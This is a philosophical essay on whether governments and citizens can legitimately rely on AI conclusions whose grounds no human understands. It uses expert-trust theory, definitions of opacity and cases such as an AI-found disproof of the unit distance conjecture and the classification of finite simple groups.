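# AI conclusions that laypeople cannot understand and AI conclusions that no human expert can understand

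## Why citizens rely on experts they cannot check

Governments make many decisions on technical grounds that most citizens cannot understand, from licensing a medicine to setting the height of a flood wall. Philosophers have long asked what makes it reasonable for people to believe the findings behind such decisions, and what gives a government the right to impose those decisions. Most answers rely on experts who understand the technical grounds and can vouch for them. Artificial intelligence complicates those answers because officials can act on an AI system's conclusion that no human understands at the time.

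A health ministry might approve a vaccine based on trial data that few citizens can understand but many statisticians can. The same ministry might then close some hospital emergency wards and enlarge others because an AI system searched through a vast number of arrangements and found this one best. Officials know what goal they gave the system, but no one can follow the reasoning that led from the goal to the plan.

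The two decisions look much alike to an ordinary citizen because she can check neither. The vaccine is a case of lay incomprehension, in which most citizens cannot understand the conclusion or its grounds (the evidence and reasoning that support it), but some human experts can. The hospital plan is a case of universal incomprehension, in which no human understands the grounds at the time in question. The conclusion itself may still be easy to state ("close the ward in this town").

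The recent American approval of Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine illustrates how much work is done by people who can read the data. In February 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the United States, declined to review the vaccine, then reversed itself two weeks later after criticism. In June the agency's own scientists pointed out shortcomings in the data (Alvarado, 2026, *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*). Two days later a panel of advisers discussed the application for six and a half hours and voted nine to none in favour (Kim, 2026, *Key FDA committee unanimously recommends its first vaccine since 2023*). Journals had published the trial results, and one university group had studied the immune responses of 75 participants and suggested why the vaccine might work better than existing ones. The FDA approved it in August. Among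 people aged 50 to 64, it had led to 27% fewer confirmed flu cases than the standard vaccine (ABC13 Houston, 2026, *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA seasonal flu vaccine*). For people over 65, Moderna still had to give the agency a comparison with the high-dose vaccine they usually receive.

A citizen who read none of this still had trained people looking for mistakes on her behalf and disagreeing in public about what they found. Nobody can do this for the hospital plan. If a doctor asks why her town lost its ward, an official can tell her what goal the ministry set and how the system's earlier plans turned out, but not what about her town led to the decision. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this opacity as typical of machine learning, where even the expert will not know how the system picked out a pattern or what the pattern is.

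### When trust in an expert is reasonable

The philosopher John Hardwig called a layperson's reliance on an expert blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks this is too pessimistic. A layperson usually does not know all the premises behind an expert's conclusion, cannot judge how well they support it and has not heard most of the counterarguments. But he may have other reasons to believe that the expert's reasons are good. For example, he has much more reason to believe a stranger who states an advanced theorem if the stranger is a mathematics professor than if the stranger is a nine-year-old, and he can tell which without knowing any mathematics.

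Some philosophers hold that a speaker's bare word already gives a hearer some reason to believe it. That is no help when two experts contradict each other, since the hearer cannot accept both. Goldman therefore asks what a novice, while remaining a novice, could use to choose between them, and lists five sources of evidence:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
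2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals of the experts by "meta-experts", including formal credentials;
4. evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
5. the experts' track records.

Experts' arguments give a novice limited help, because much of what an expert says is esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true. But if one expert in a debate rebuts every point and the other never does, the novice has some evidence of who knows more, even though he cannot judge the rebuttals themselves. Goldman warns that a polished performance can mislead the novice here.

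Agreement is trickier, and Goldman works it out with probabilities. Let H be the disputed claim. On learning that expert X believes H, the novice should multiply his odds on H by

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

If a second expert, Y, agrees, he should multiply again by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Suppose X is four times as likely to believe H when it is true as when it is false. Learning that X believes H then moves even odds on H to 4 to 1. If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, he will agree with X whether or not H is true, so his agreement leaves the odds at 4 to 1, as would that of a thousand such disciples. An independent colleague as reliable as X who agreed would move them to 16 to 1. Even if Y sometimes disagrees with X, his agreement adds nothing if he is as likely to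 follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement counts only if he had some chance of detecting X's errors, either because he gathered evidence of his own or because he examined X's reasons critically and found that they held up.

Credentials are also a form of agreement, since a university certifies people who have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias that runs through a whole field is much harder to spot, because the experts who might expose it are biased in the same way.

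Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone standing in the street there will be able to tell. If someone keeps answering such questions correctly in advance, a novice can conclude that they must have some special way of knowing, without understanding what it is. A novice can likewise judge a mechanic by whether the repairs work. But novices can seldom look up an expert's track record, and a juror facing two expert witnesses has no chance to.

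Goldman considers what an individual should believe. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, applies the problem to politics. Policy should rest on good science and be democratically legitimate, but these demands seem to conflict if voters cannot assess the science. Anderson argues that voters need only judge whom to believe, and that anyone with a high-school education and access to the Web can do so.

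Anderson's first criterion is expertise, which she ranks by level. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree, scientists from other fields, outsiders with a relevant skill (such as a statistician checking the statistics) and scientists trained in the field. Above them are active researchers, then those whose findings other experts build on, and finally the leaders of the field. The weight their testimony deserves rises steeply over the top three levels. Her second criterion is honesty. Conflicts of interest count against a witness, as do past fraud, cherry-picked data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.

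Anderson also requires what she calls epistemic responsibility, which is roughly a willingness to answer to other inquirers. People fail this test if they avoid peer review, promote crackpot theories or associate with those who do, or keep repeating a claim after someone has refuted it. In her example, a denier of evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A paleontologist lists a series of them leading to modern whales, and the denier repeats his claim. A layperson can see that he has not replied to the evidence. He would have passed the test if he had said that two of the animals were reptiles, even though that is false, and Anderson accepts this result. The test identifies people who have stopped arguing, but a careful charlatan could pass it.

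Finally, the layperson should find out whether the trustworthy experts agree, using literature reviews, surveys of experts and reports from scientific academies. If the experts disagree, Anderson advises suspending judgment. Information about the consensus on human-caused climate change was easy to find. One review she cites found that 75% of papers endorsed the theory or took it for granted, 25% took no position and none rejected it. Many Americans still doubted it, so Anderson's case is only that citizens are able to judge experts well, not that they do. She blames irresponsible media, social circles divided by party and a habit of distrusting experts whose findings offend one's values.

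### What legitimacy is

Even if the citizen has every reason to believe that the ministry's experts are right, the ministry may lack the right to impose its decision on her. Legitimacy gives a public authority that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes disputes about the details, such as whether a legitimate command always creates a duty to obey, but the core idea is a right to rule, not just the power to do so.

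Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority has this right. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" for the belief itself, which is useful for explaining why people obey. Either the belief or the right can exist without the other. A skilful propagandist may persuade a population to accept a rule he has no right to impose, and many people may distrust a proper vaccine approval. A survey of public trust in AI decisions therefore measures perceived legitimacy, not whether the trust is deserved.

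Legitimacy is also distinct from truth and from good results. Most people would say that citizens must pay a tax passed by an elected parliament even if the law was based on a mistaken forecast. They would also say that a junta gains no right to collect taxes by happening upon the best possible tax law. Philosophers disagree about how much good results can contribute to the right to rule, and their theories fall into three families.

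People who hold outcome theories, whom philosophers call instrumentalists, judge a way of making decisions solely by the quality of its results. They value democracy to the extent that it produces better decisions than the alternatives, and some would give up political equality for a fairer society overall. An instrumentalist assessing the hospital plan would mostly want to know how patients fare.

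According to procedural theories, a decision is legitimate if citizens had their say as equals in a fair process, whatever the quality of the result. One reason proceduralists give is that people disagree too deeply about what counts as a good result for legitimacy to depend on it. The philosopher David Estlund objects that a coin toss is also fair. Proceduralists reply that only democracy publicly treats people as equals.

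Mixed theories require both. Jürgen Habermas held that public deliberation makes decisions legitimate only because citizens can expect it to produce reasonable ones. Estlund's version requires a procedure that is better than chance, and about the best available, at finding good answers. He also requires that this claim about the procedure be acceptable from every reasonable point of view.

These theorists also disagree about deference to experts. Cristina Lafont argues that a government owes its citizens a justification, and that they should not have to defer blindly once somebody else has found the correct answer. Fabienne Peter thinks this worry is overstated and accepts that legitimate decision-making may sometimes require deference. Writers on AI often side with Lafont. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls opacity a "legitimacy defect" and asks for explanations that ordinary audiences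 can follow. This demand is more plausible if it requires only that someone be able to explain a decision to the people it affects, since the flu vaccine would fail the test too if every citizen had to master the grounds. The person explaining the decision would presumably have to understand it first.

### Delegated understanding

Modern states mostly depend on delegated understanding, in which citizens do not understand the grounds for a technical conclusion themselves but rely on experts who do and who can answer for those grounds. These experts, or the agencies that employ them, act as intermediaries who vouch for technical results to the public. Goldman and Anderson can be read as telling citizens how to choose these delegates. Several of their tests make sense only if some delegate understands the content.

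| Test | Must some expert grasp the content? |
|---|---|
| Arguments and rebuttals (Goldman); peer review and answering critics (Anderson) | Yes. Nobody can meet an objection to reasoning they cannot follow. |
| Credentials (Goldman); the ladder of expertise (Anderson) | Yes. A degree shows command of a field's methods, and is little help with a conclusion those methods cannot reach. |
| Agreement (Goldman); consensus (Anderson) | Yes, if the experts agree because they examined the reasons. No, if each gathered independent evidence. |
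| Interests (Goldman); honesty (Anderson) | Partly. Anyone can find out who paid for a study, but it usually takes an expert to notice cherry-picked data. |
| Track record (Goldman) | No. Anyone can look up on the day of the eclipse. |

If every expert endorses the hospital plan because the system recommended it, they are all non-discriminating reflectors, and their agreement adds no evidence beyond the system's own output. The system's track record is still evidence, but it is weaker than the astronomer's. The public can see whether the new wards work tolerably well but will never see how the rejected plans would have done, so novices may never be able to check the claim that the plan was best.

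The doctor would still have no one to argue with about her ward even if someone who only passes on reliable answers from a machine counted as an expert. Goldman's 2001 definition requires an expert to have a large stock of true beliefs in the field and the skill to apply them to new questions, so that person would fall short. A later paper, also called *Experts*, describes an account on which an expert is simply someone able to help laypeople cognitively. On the face of it, that person could qualify under this account without understanding the answers.

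Delegation has always been imperfect. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, traces the difficulty to Rousseau, who saw in 1755 that a ruler cannot survey a whole people and must rely on intermediaries. It is also hard to see what the intermediaries are doing, so governments appoint others to watch them. Human experts sometimes give poor explanations too, and some philosophers suspect that demanding better ones from machines is a double standard. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) notes that legislatures and courts struggle to oversee expert agencies but manage some oversight by imposing procedural requirements. In all these cases, though, someone in the chain normally understood the matter, even if the overseers did not.

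Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, saw a fundamental problem for democracy in relying on a system that is supposedly superior to humans but cannot explain its decisions. Whether he was right depends on why citizens need experts to understand the conclusions they rely on. If an expert's understanding matters only as a sign that a conclusion is reliable, other signs of reliability might do as well when no expert understands it. But if citizens are owed an explanation from someone who knows why the conclusion is right, even a flawless track record would not provide one.

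## What it means not to understand a conclusion

People who say that nobody understands an AI system's conclusion can mean several things, which a case from medicine helps to separate. Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that learn from hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients will die. The most accurate was a neural network, a program that adjusts a large number of internal weights until its outputs fit the data. Patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk of death than other patients, because hospitals usually send them straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowers their risk of dying. Without that explanation, the prediction looks like a mistake, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

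Suppose the network gives a low risk score to one patient with asthma. There are five things about this conclusion that a person might or might not understand:

1. what it says (this patient will probably survive);
2. the steps that support it, which are its grounds (the calculation that leads from her record to the score);
3. why it is true (she will get intensive care);
4. the evidence that its source is reliable (the network predicted deaths better than rival models did);
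5. what follows from it for action (she still needs a bed in intensive care).

A manager who has read only the accuracy figures knows what the score means and has good reason to believe it, but he might still send the patient home, which could kill her. An experienced nurse may know why the score is right and why the patient must stay, even if she can't follow any of the calculation. An engineer with enough time could check the network's arithmetic line by line and never learn that intensive care helps explain the score.

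### Secrecy, illiteracy and scale

People also fail to understand for different reasons. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems that sort people or messages, such as credit scoring and spam filters.

In the simplest form of opacity, a company or government keeps a system's workings secret. *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a commentary on Burrell's paper, gives two usual motives, which are to stop rivals from copying a valuable system and to stop people from gaming it. Google has both reasons to hide how it ranks search results. Legislators could remove this kind of opacity by changing secrecy laws, or they could appoint auditors to inspect the systems for the public, much as regulators inspect medicines.

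People may also fail to understand a conclusion because they are technically illiterate. Even if a bank published the code of its credit-scoring program, most of its customers could not read it. Schools could teach more programming, and specialist journalists could explain the code to everyone else.

The last form comes from a mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning. A learning system may work through billions of examples, each with thousands of properties, and it keeps changing its rules as it does so. The resulting rules may sort applicants well without matching any reason a bank clerk could state. Better laws and schools would not help here. The commentary concludes that the only remedy is to redesign the system so that it does not depend on such rules.

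Technical illiteracy produces lay incomprehension, because the customer cannot read the program but a programmer can. The mismatch of scale produces universal incomprehension, because even the programmer who built the system is no better able than the customer to explain why it refused the loan. Secrecy fits neither term well, because people inside the company may understand their system perfectly. Outsiders can find it hard to tell secrecy from the other two, since a bank that calls its model too complicated to explain may simply prefer not to explain it.

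### Humphreys on opacity

Most later authors start from the definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the parts that bear on whether to believe its result. He calls the process essentially opaque to the person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

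Opacity that is not essential can be called practical, though Humphreys has no separate name for it. A proof is practically opaque to a student who has not read it yet, but it may become clear once they do. Humphreys thinks that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because the calculations are too fast and too numerous for any person or group to reproduce. Some philosophers reply that people could in principle do the same calculations by hand, which Humphreys calls a fantasy. A weather forecast that took a million years to work out would come too late to be useful, and he thinks philosophers should ask what people can know in practice.

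According to Humphreys, philosophers had nearly always treated knowledge as something that humans produce and possess, but in a growing number of fields the best authority is now a machine. He calls the result an "anthropocentric predicament", the problem of how humans can understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities. He distinguishes a fully automated science, in which this problem would no longer matter, from the present hybrid one, in which machines do much of the work and people still have to use the results.

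Other philosophers have found problems with both the definition and the pessimism. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) objects that it is unclear which elements of a process count as relevant. If they are large, such as the state of the simulated climate in a given year, a scientist could know them all because there are so few. If they are as small as single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. On either reading, a simulation might not be opaque.

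Juan Durán and Nico Formanek tried to repair the definition by calling a process opaque when nobody can check it by hand. Beisbart thinks this is still too narrow. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every calculation in a simulation. She may still not understand the simulation, because knowing the steps doesn't necessarily show her which earlier values caused a later one, or what would have happened if one of them had been different.

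Beisbart gives the real example of a British climate model that predicted a rise in sea level of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists know in outline why the model gives this figure. They know its starting conditions and equations, and they have tested whether the program solves those equations properly. But they find it extremely hard to infer how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently. Beisbart adopts the philosopher Alison Hills's idea that someone who understands why a thing is so can also draw the right conclusions about similar cases. He therefore treats opacity as a matter of degree, depending on how difficult it is for humans to know and understand why an outcome arises.

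Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, argues more directly against the idea that machines are pushing humans out of science. Humphreys had extended his worry to neural networks, whose internal representations may not correspond to any human concept. Ratti replies that this hinders only some scientific goals. Cancer biologists cannot turn a large machine-learning model into an account of which parts of a cell act on which others, but they can still use it to sort tumours into molecular types and compare the results with clinical and laboratory measurements. He adds that opacity affects only one part of a machine-learning system, since people choose the problem, the data and the measure of success.

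The point about goals seems right, and it is another reason to say which of the five things someone fails to understand. The point about human choices is less reassuring, because in the earlier example of the hospital plan, the ministry chose the system's goal too and still could not tell the doctor why her town lost its ward. Ratti also admits that if the tools are good at classifying and bad at explaining, biologists may come to favour the questions that the tools can answer.

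The philosopher Ramón Alvarado makes another, more pessimistic criticism of Humphreys. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021), he argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from people's limitations, so it would remain even if people were more capable.

### The two terms defined

Humphreys's definition refers to a particular person at a particular time. Lay and universal incomprehension refer to whole populations, but their definitions must also specify a time and what people fail to understand. Let K be any one of the five things listed above about some conclusion, and let t be a time.

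- There is lay incomprehension of K at t if most citizens do not understand K at t but some human experts do.
- There is universal incomprehension of K at t if no human being understands K at t.

Unless otherwise specified, K is the conclusion's grounds. Someone understands the grounds if she can follow the steps, see how they fit together and say what would go wrong if one of them failed. Beisbart's Susan would not meet this demanding standard, and neither would the engineer who checked the network's arithmetic. People can meet it to different degrees, so there will be borderline cases. Other cases fall between the two definitions because different experts understand different parts and nobody understands the whole.

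The definitions concern whether anyone currently understands, not whether anyone could. If an AI system writes a proof that nobody has read, there is by definition universal incomprehension of its grounds, which may end when a mathematician reads it. Whether any result must stay permanently beyond human understanding is a separate question.

It also matters whether a critic means that nobody understands how an AI reached a conclusion or why the conclusion is true. Nobody may be able to follow the steps by which a large network scores a pneumonia patient, yet many doctors understand why the score is right. The objection that "nobody understands" the score would then be correct only about the steps.

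### Opaque machines and opaque results

Burrell describes the process by which an algorithm sorts its inputs, and Humphreys describes the process by which a simulation gets from its starting conditions to its output. Legitimacy depends more on the grounds that officials can offer for a conclusion, and those can be clear even if the process that produced the conclusion is not. For example, a person who solves a crossword clue may have no idea how she did it, but other people can still see that the answer fits.

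| | Some people understand the grounds of the result | Nobody understands the grounds of the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Some people understand how the machine works** | A spreadsheet that compares flu cases in the two groups of a vaccine trial | A climate simulation whose authors wrote the code but cannot work through its calculations |
| **Nobody understands how the machine works** | The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | The hospital plan |

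The unit distance conjecture is a useful case because the result was understandable even though the machine that produced it was about as opaque as machines get. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if n points lie in a plane. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős improved on this by picking a whole number m that is the sum of two squares in many different ways, so that many pairs of grid points are √m apart, and then shrinking the grid until √m became 1. This gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and most experts believed him.

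On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models, which was not built specifically for mathematics, had proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of n, the proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. Nine mathematicians from outside the company checked the argument and wrote a shorter version. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents that version in a few pages, and the main idea is not hard to follow.

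Erdős's grid can be thought of as a number system, made up of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The new proof uses richer number systems in which every number has f coordinates, each of which is a point in the plane. Let U be the set of numbers in such a system whose coordinates all have size exactly 1. Now collect every number whose coordinates all have size at most R. If x is one whose coordinates are no larger than R − 1, then adding any member of U to x gives another number in the collection, exactly one unit away from x in every coordinate. The collection therefore contains at least

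½ × (size of U) × (how many numbers have all coordinates of size at most R − 1)

pairs of this kind. Keeping one coordinate of each number and discarding the rest turns the collection into a set of points in the plane, and the pairs are still one unit apart.

The proof still needs number systems in which U is large enough. Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build an endless series of them with larger and larger f. In these systems the set has at most A^f points and at least ½B^f pairs, where B is larger than A and neither depends on f. So n points give at least about n^(log B / log A) pairs, and the exponent stays above 1 as f grows. In the version by Alon and colleagues it exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38. Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon raised the excess to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). He could hardly have done this knowing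 only that the original proof was correct.

How the model arrived at the proof is much less clear. It built its number systems in steps of degree 3, although steps of degree 2 would have been slightly simpler. The nine mathematicians do not know why, and their only hint is a line in the model's written reasoning about "nuisances" in the simpler case. Outsiders have limited material because the document OpenAI released, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, is a rewritten summary. Some of the opacity is therefore secrecy in Burrell's sense, but publishing everything might not remove the rest. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggested that a lot of additional thought might lie behind each step the model writes down.

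People still understood the proof. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check it, said it did not take him long to convince himself that it was right. Arul Shankar called it a very "human" proof. Victor Wang thought the checking had gone fairly smoothly because the argument was short, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. The same model could produce a proof ten times as long, and perhaps nobody would take the trouble to read it, even if every step were readable.

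The nine did not all understand the same things. Gowers, who has won the Fields Medal, wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. For this result he was closer to a layperson than to an expert, and he relied on colleagues. Thomas Bloom asked whether mathematicians now understood discrete geometry better, and answered with "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory is more relevant to such problems than anyone had suspected, but it provided no powerful new geometric tools.

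The case also shows why the definitions must specify a time. When the model first produced its proof, no human understood the grounds for the result. By the day of the announcement several people did, so the case had changed from universal to lay incomprehension. More people have come to understand them since. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) looks for a way to prove the result with as little algebraic number theory as possible.

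Others translated the proof into Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument against fixed logical rules. The version described in *Beyond the Library* (2026) is 14,831 lines long and assumes two older theorems. Such a check is excellent evidence that the proof is correct, whether or not anyone understands the argument.

### Medicines that nobody can explain

Medicine has long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that people who accept such treatments should not insist on explanations from medical AI.

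London thinks that explanations in medicine are often less reliable than the evidence they are meant to explain. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually have a theory of why they should work. For many years surgeons treating breast cancer removed as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed the theory was false. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation, and that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models is "a lethal prejudice".

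He does want regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. He would say that the pneumonia network was right about who dies under standard care, but that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs care. Caruana and colleagues instead responded to the case by preferring a less accurate model that they could read, so that they could correct the weight it gave to asthma.

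Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, accept that the comparison with medicines is a powerful argument against banning opaque systems altogether. But they object that an accurate system does not necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors have to interpret its output and decide what to do. They cite a study in which some pathologists wanted a system only to mark suspicious areas of an image, which they would then judge themselves. For these doctors, knowing why the system had marked an area could matter more than how often it was right. Doctors may also ignore a system they cannot understand, however accurate it is. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical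 AI system that lacks an explanation.

The definitions help show how far London's comparison applies. Nobody fully understands why lithium stabilises mood, so there is universal incomprehension on that point. But the grounds for concluding that it does are clinical trials, and any competent statistician can explain how researchers randomly divided the patients, what they measured and why chance is an unlikely explanation of the difference. For the grounds there is only lay incomprehension, and delegated understanding works as it did for the flu vaccine.

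The example shows that people can reasonably act on a conclusion when nobody knows why it is true. But in medicine somebody normally understands the grounds for the conclusion, so the example does not show that people can reasonably act on one when nobody understands the grounds.

Whether AI systems resemble medicines in this respect depends on the conclusion. Suppose researchers test a program that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The claim that the program is accurate rests on a trial, which experts can understand as well as they understand a trial of lithium. The claim that a particular patient has the disease is harder to understand, because nobody can follow how the program got from her photograph to the diagnosis. But her doctor would be in a similar position if he prescribed her lithium, knowing that it had helped many patients like her but not how it would help her.

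No such trial has tested the hospital plan. The ministry cannot close the same ward in a thousand similar towns, keep it open in a thousand others and compare deaths.

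## Results that experts understand only in parts

Some results fall between the vaccine trial, which a statistician can explain, and the hospital plan, which nobody can explain. At least one expert understands each part of the grounds for these results, but no single expert understands all the parts. Scientists relied on this kind of distributed understanding long before AI.

Two claims about such a result are easy to confuse:

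- For each part, there is someone who understands it.
- There is someone who understands every part.

Each part of a result can have an expert who understands it even if nobody understands all the parts. Suppose a flood defence plan rests on a rainfall forecast, a model of the river and an estimate of how much water the soil can hold. A meteorologist, a hydrologist and a soil scientist might each understand only one of these. If a resident challenges the soil estimate, the ministry can send the soil scientist to answer her, but it has nobody who could defend the whole plan.

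When many people share the work behind a result, one person may still understand all of it. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes the huge mathematical tables that Gaspard de Prony organised during the French Revolution. Each of his human computers needed to know only her own step, but an elite mathematician brought the whole process together and could in principle check any of it. In modern science, there is often nobody who can do this.

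### Experts who rely on other experts

John Hardwig, whose pessimism about laypeople Goldman disputed, thought that experts are laypeople for much of their working lives. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig 1985) accepts, as Goldman later did, that a layperson can have good reasons to trust an expert she cannot follow. Hardwig had tried and failed to master first-year calculus, so he might never be able to follow the evidence for relativity. He concludes that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, because someone who relied on nobody would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs.

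Hardwig's main example of experts in the same position is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. The team fired a beam of high-energy light into a chamber of liquid hydrogen at Stanford to measure how often this produces "charmed" particles, which decay almost at once. William Bugg, one of the authors, told Hardwig that the team spent about 50 person-years building and improving the equipment and another 50 collecting data. Five groups in different places then searched more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 promising events and found 47 that showed charmed particles. One of these groups spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data, which brings the total to about 160 person-years before counting the rest of the analysis.

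Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in their own paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

Hardwig illustrates the situation with a chain of four people. Alice knows m and Bob knows n. Carol accepts m on Alice's word and knows that m implies o. Dan accepts n from Bob and o from Carol, and knows that n and o together imply p. Nobody has all the evidence for p, so Hardwig thinks we must choose between two odd conclusions. Either Dan knows p "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows p. He suspects that most philosophers will find the second easier to accept, since it lets them keep the view that knowledge requires understanding and evidence. Both options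 trouble him because they make rationality depend on trust, which he thinks threatens individual autonomy and even democracy.

In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that when Carol relies on Alice, she needs Alice to be honest, competent and careful, and to know the limits of her own competence. Carol could repeat Alice's experiment, but scientists rarely do this unless a result is important and looks suspicious. Hardwig also argued that peer review and replication reduce but do not remove the need to trust a colleague's character.

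So an expert who vouches for a result to the public often relies on other people for most of it. This weakens any simple contrast between AI systems and human experts who "understand". But Hardwig also insists that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence, as Dan's chain does with Alice and Bob. The hospital plan's chain ends with a machine instead.

### The enormous theorem

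The classification of finite simple groups suggests that even mathematicians sometimes have to trust parts of a result to others, although anyone who can follow a proof can check it without trusting its author.

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways of rotating a cube so that it looks the same. Doing two rotations in a row gives another rotation in the collection, and every rotation can be undone. Simple groups do not break down into smaller groups, much as prime numbers do not break down into smaller factors. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups. All but 26 belong to infinite families, and the largest of these exceptions (the Monster) has about 8 × 10^53 elements.

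Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The University of Warwick's *Classification of Finite Simple Groups* gives 20,000. Even Daniel Gorenstein, who came closest to managing the project, could only estimate its length in 1980 at between 5,000 and 10,000 pages. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023), in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, take his vagueness as a sign that he did not fully understand the proof either.

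Nobody has read the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Perhaps a dozen people once had a fairly detailed overview, and even specialists could not always follow one another's papers. When Gorenstein reviewed a 1969 paper by John Walter, he admitted that he had not read the argument in complete detail. He later told an interviewer that the referee hadn't been able to follow it either. Another reviewer made the same admission about a 260-page paper that Gorenstein had co-written. Group theorists accepted such papers partly because they knew and trusted the authors, as Hardwig would have predicted.

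Habgood-Coote and Tanswell argue that the group theorists knew the proof collectively, in the way that NASA knows how to build a space shuttle. One employee understands the software, another understands the fuel, and together the employees know enough to build the shuttle. Some people must also know how the pieces fit together.

Mistakes can arise when results are combined, even if each result is correct. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translated large parts of the proof into Lean. *FormaTheoria*, their paper, describes how two papers may use one name for different objects, or define the same object under different conventions. A theorem from one paper may then not have the meaning that the other paper's argument requires. The papers can also leave out whole cases. Gorenstein declared that the proof had been complete since February 1981, but for the quasithin groups it relied on a faulty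 sketch. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed that gap only in 2004, in two volumes totalling more than 1,200 pages. Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later supplied a proof for another omitted case.

The mathematicians also worried that their knowledge would die with them. In 1983 Gorenstein warned that the proof might "gradually become lost to the living world of mathematics". Smith repeated the warning in 2015, saying that he and his colleagues were getting old and could die, retire or forget. Some of what they knew was not in the papers, including tricks of the trade, a sense of how the argument fit together, and "well-known" theorems that nobody had written down. Several of them have therefore been writing a second-generation proof, which they expected to take eleven volumes and 3,000 to 4,000 pages.

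Understanding that is divided among experts can therefore be lost, even with no AI involved. If only one living person understands some part of a proof, no one understands that part once she dies. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell accept that this may have happened to parts of the classification of finite simple groups by 2004.

### Climate models and the missing culprit

When someone finds a counterexample or a gap in the classification, mathematicians can at least try to trace it to a particular paper. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that scientists cannot similarly trace a large climate model's errors to the parts that cause them.

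A climate model can contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Creel explains in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that scientists assemble it from smaller models of the atmosphere, oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation. Whenever they add one, they have to adjust the others. Over the years the model accumulates "kludges", local fixes that make the program work but have no basis in theory.

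Suppose the finished model overestimates twentieth-century temperatures. The error may come from the cloud component or the ocean component. Or perhaps the ocean component has been wrong for years and somebody once adjusted the cloud component to compensate, so that the model works well except under unusual conditions. Then replacing the ocean component with a better one could make the results worse. Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that no one can trace the model's successes or failures to particular components. The cloud specialist and the oceanographer can each explain their own component, but nobody can tell which one caused the error.

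Creel thinks this is too pessimistic, because there are several kinds of transparency and a scientist may not need all of them. The scientist might know which algorithm a program follows, how the code carries it out, or what happened when a particular computer ran it on particular data. Kludges mostly obscure the algorithm, so a scientist looking for a fault in one run might still find it by examining that run.

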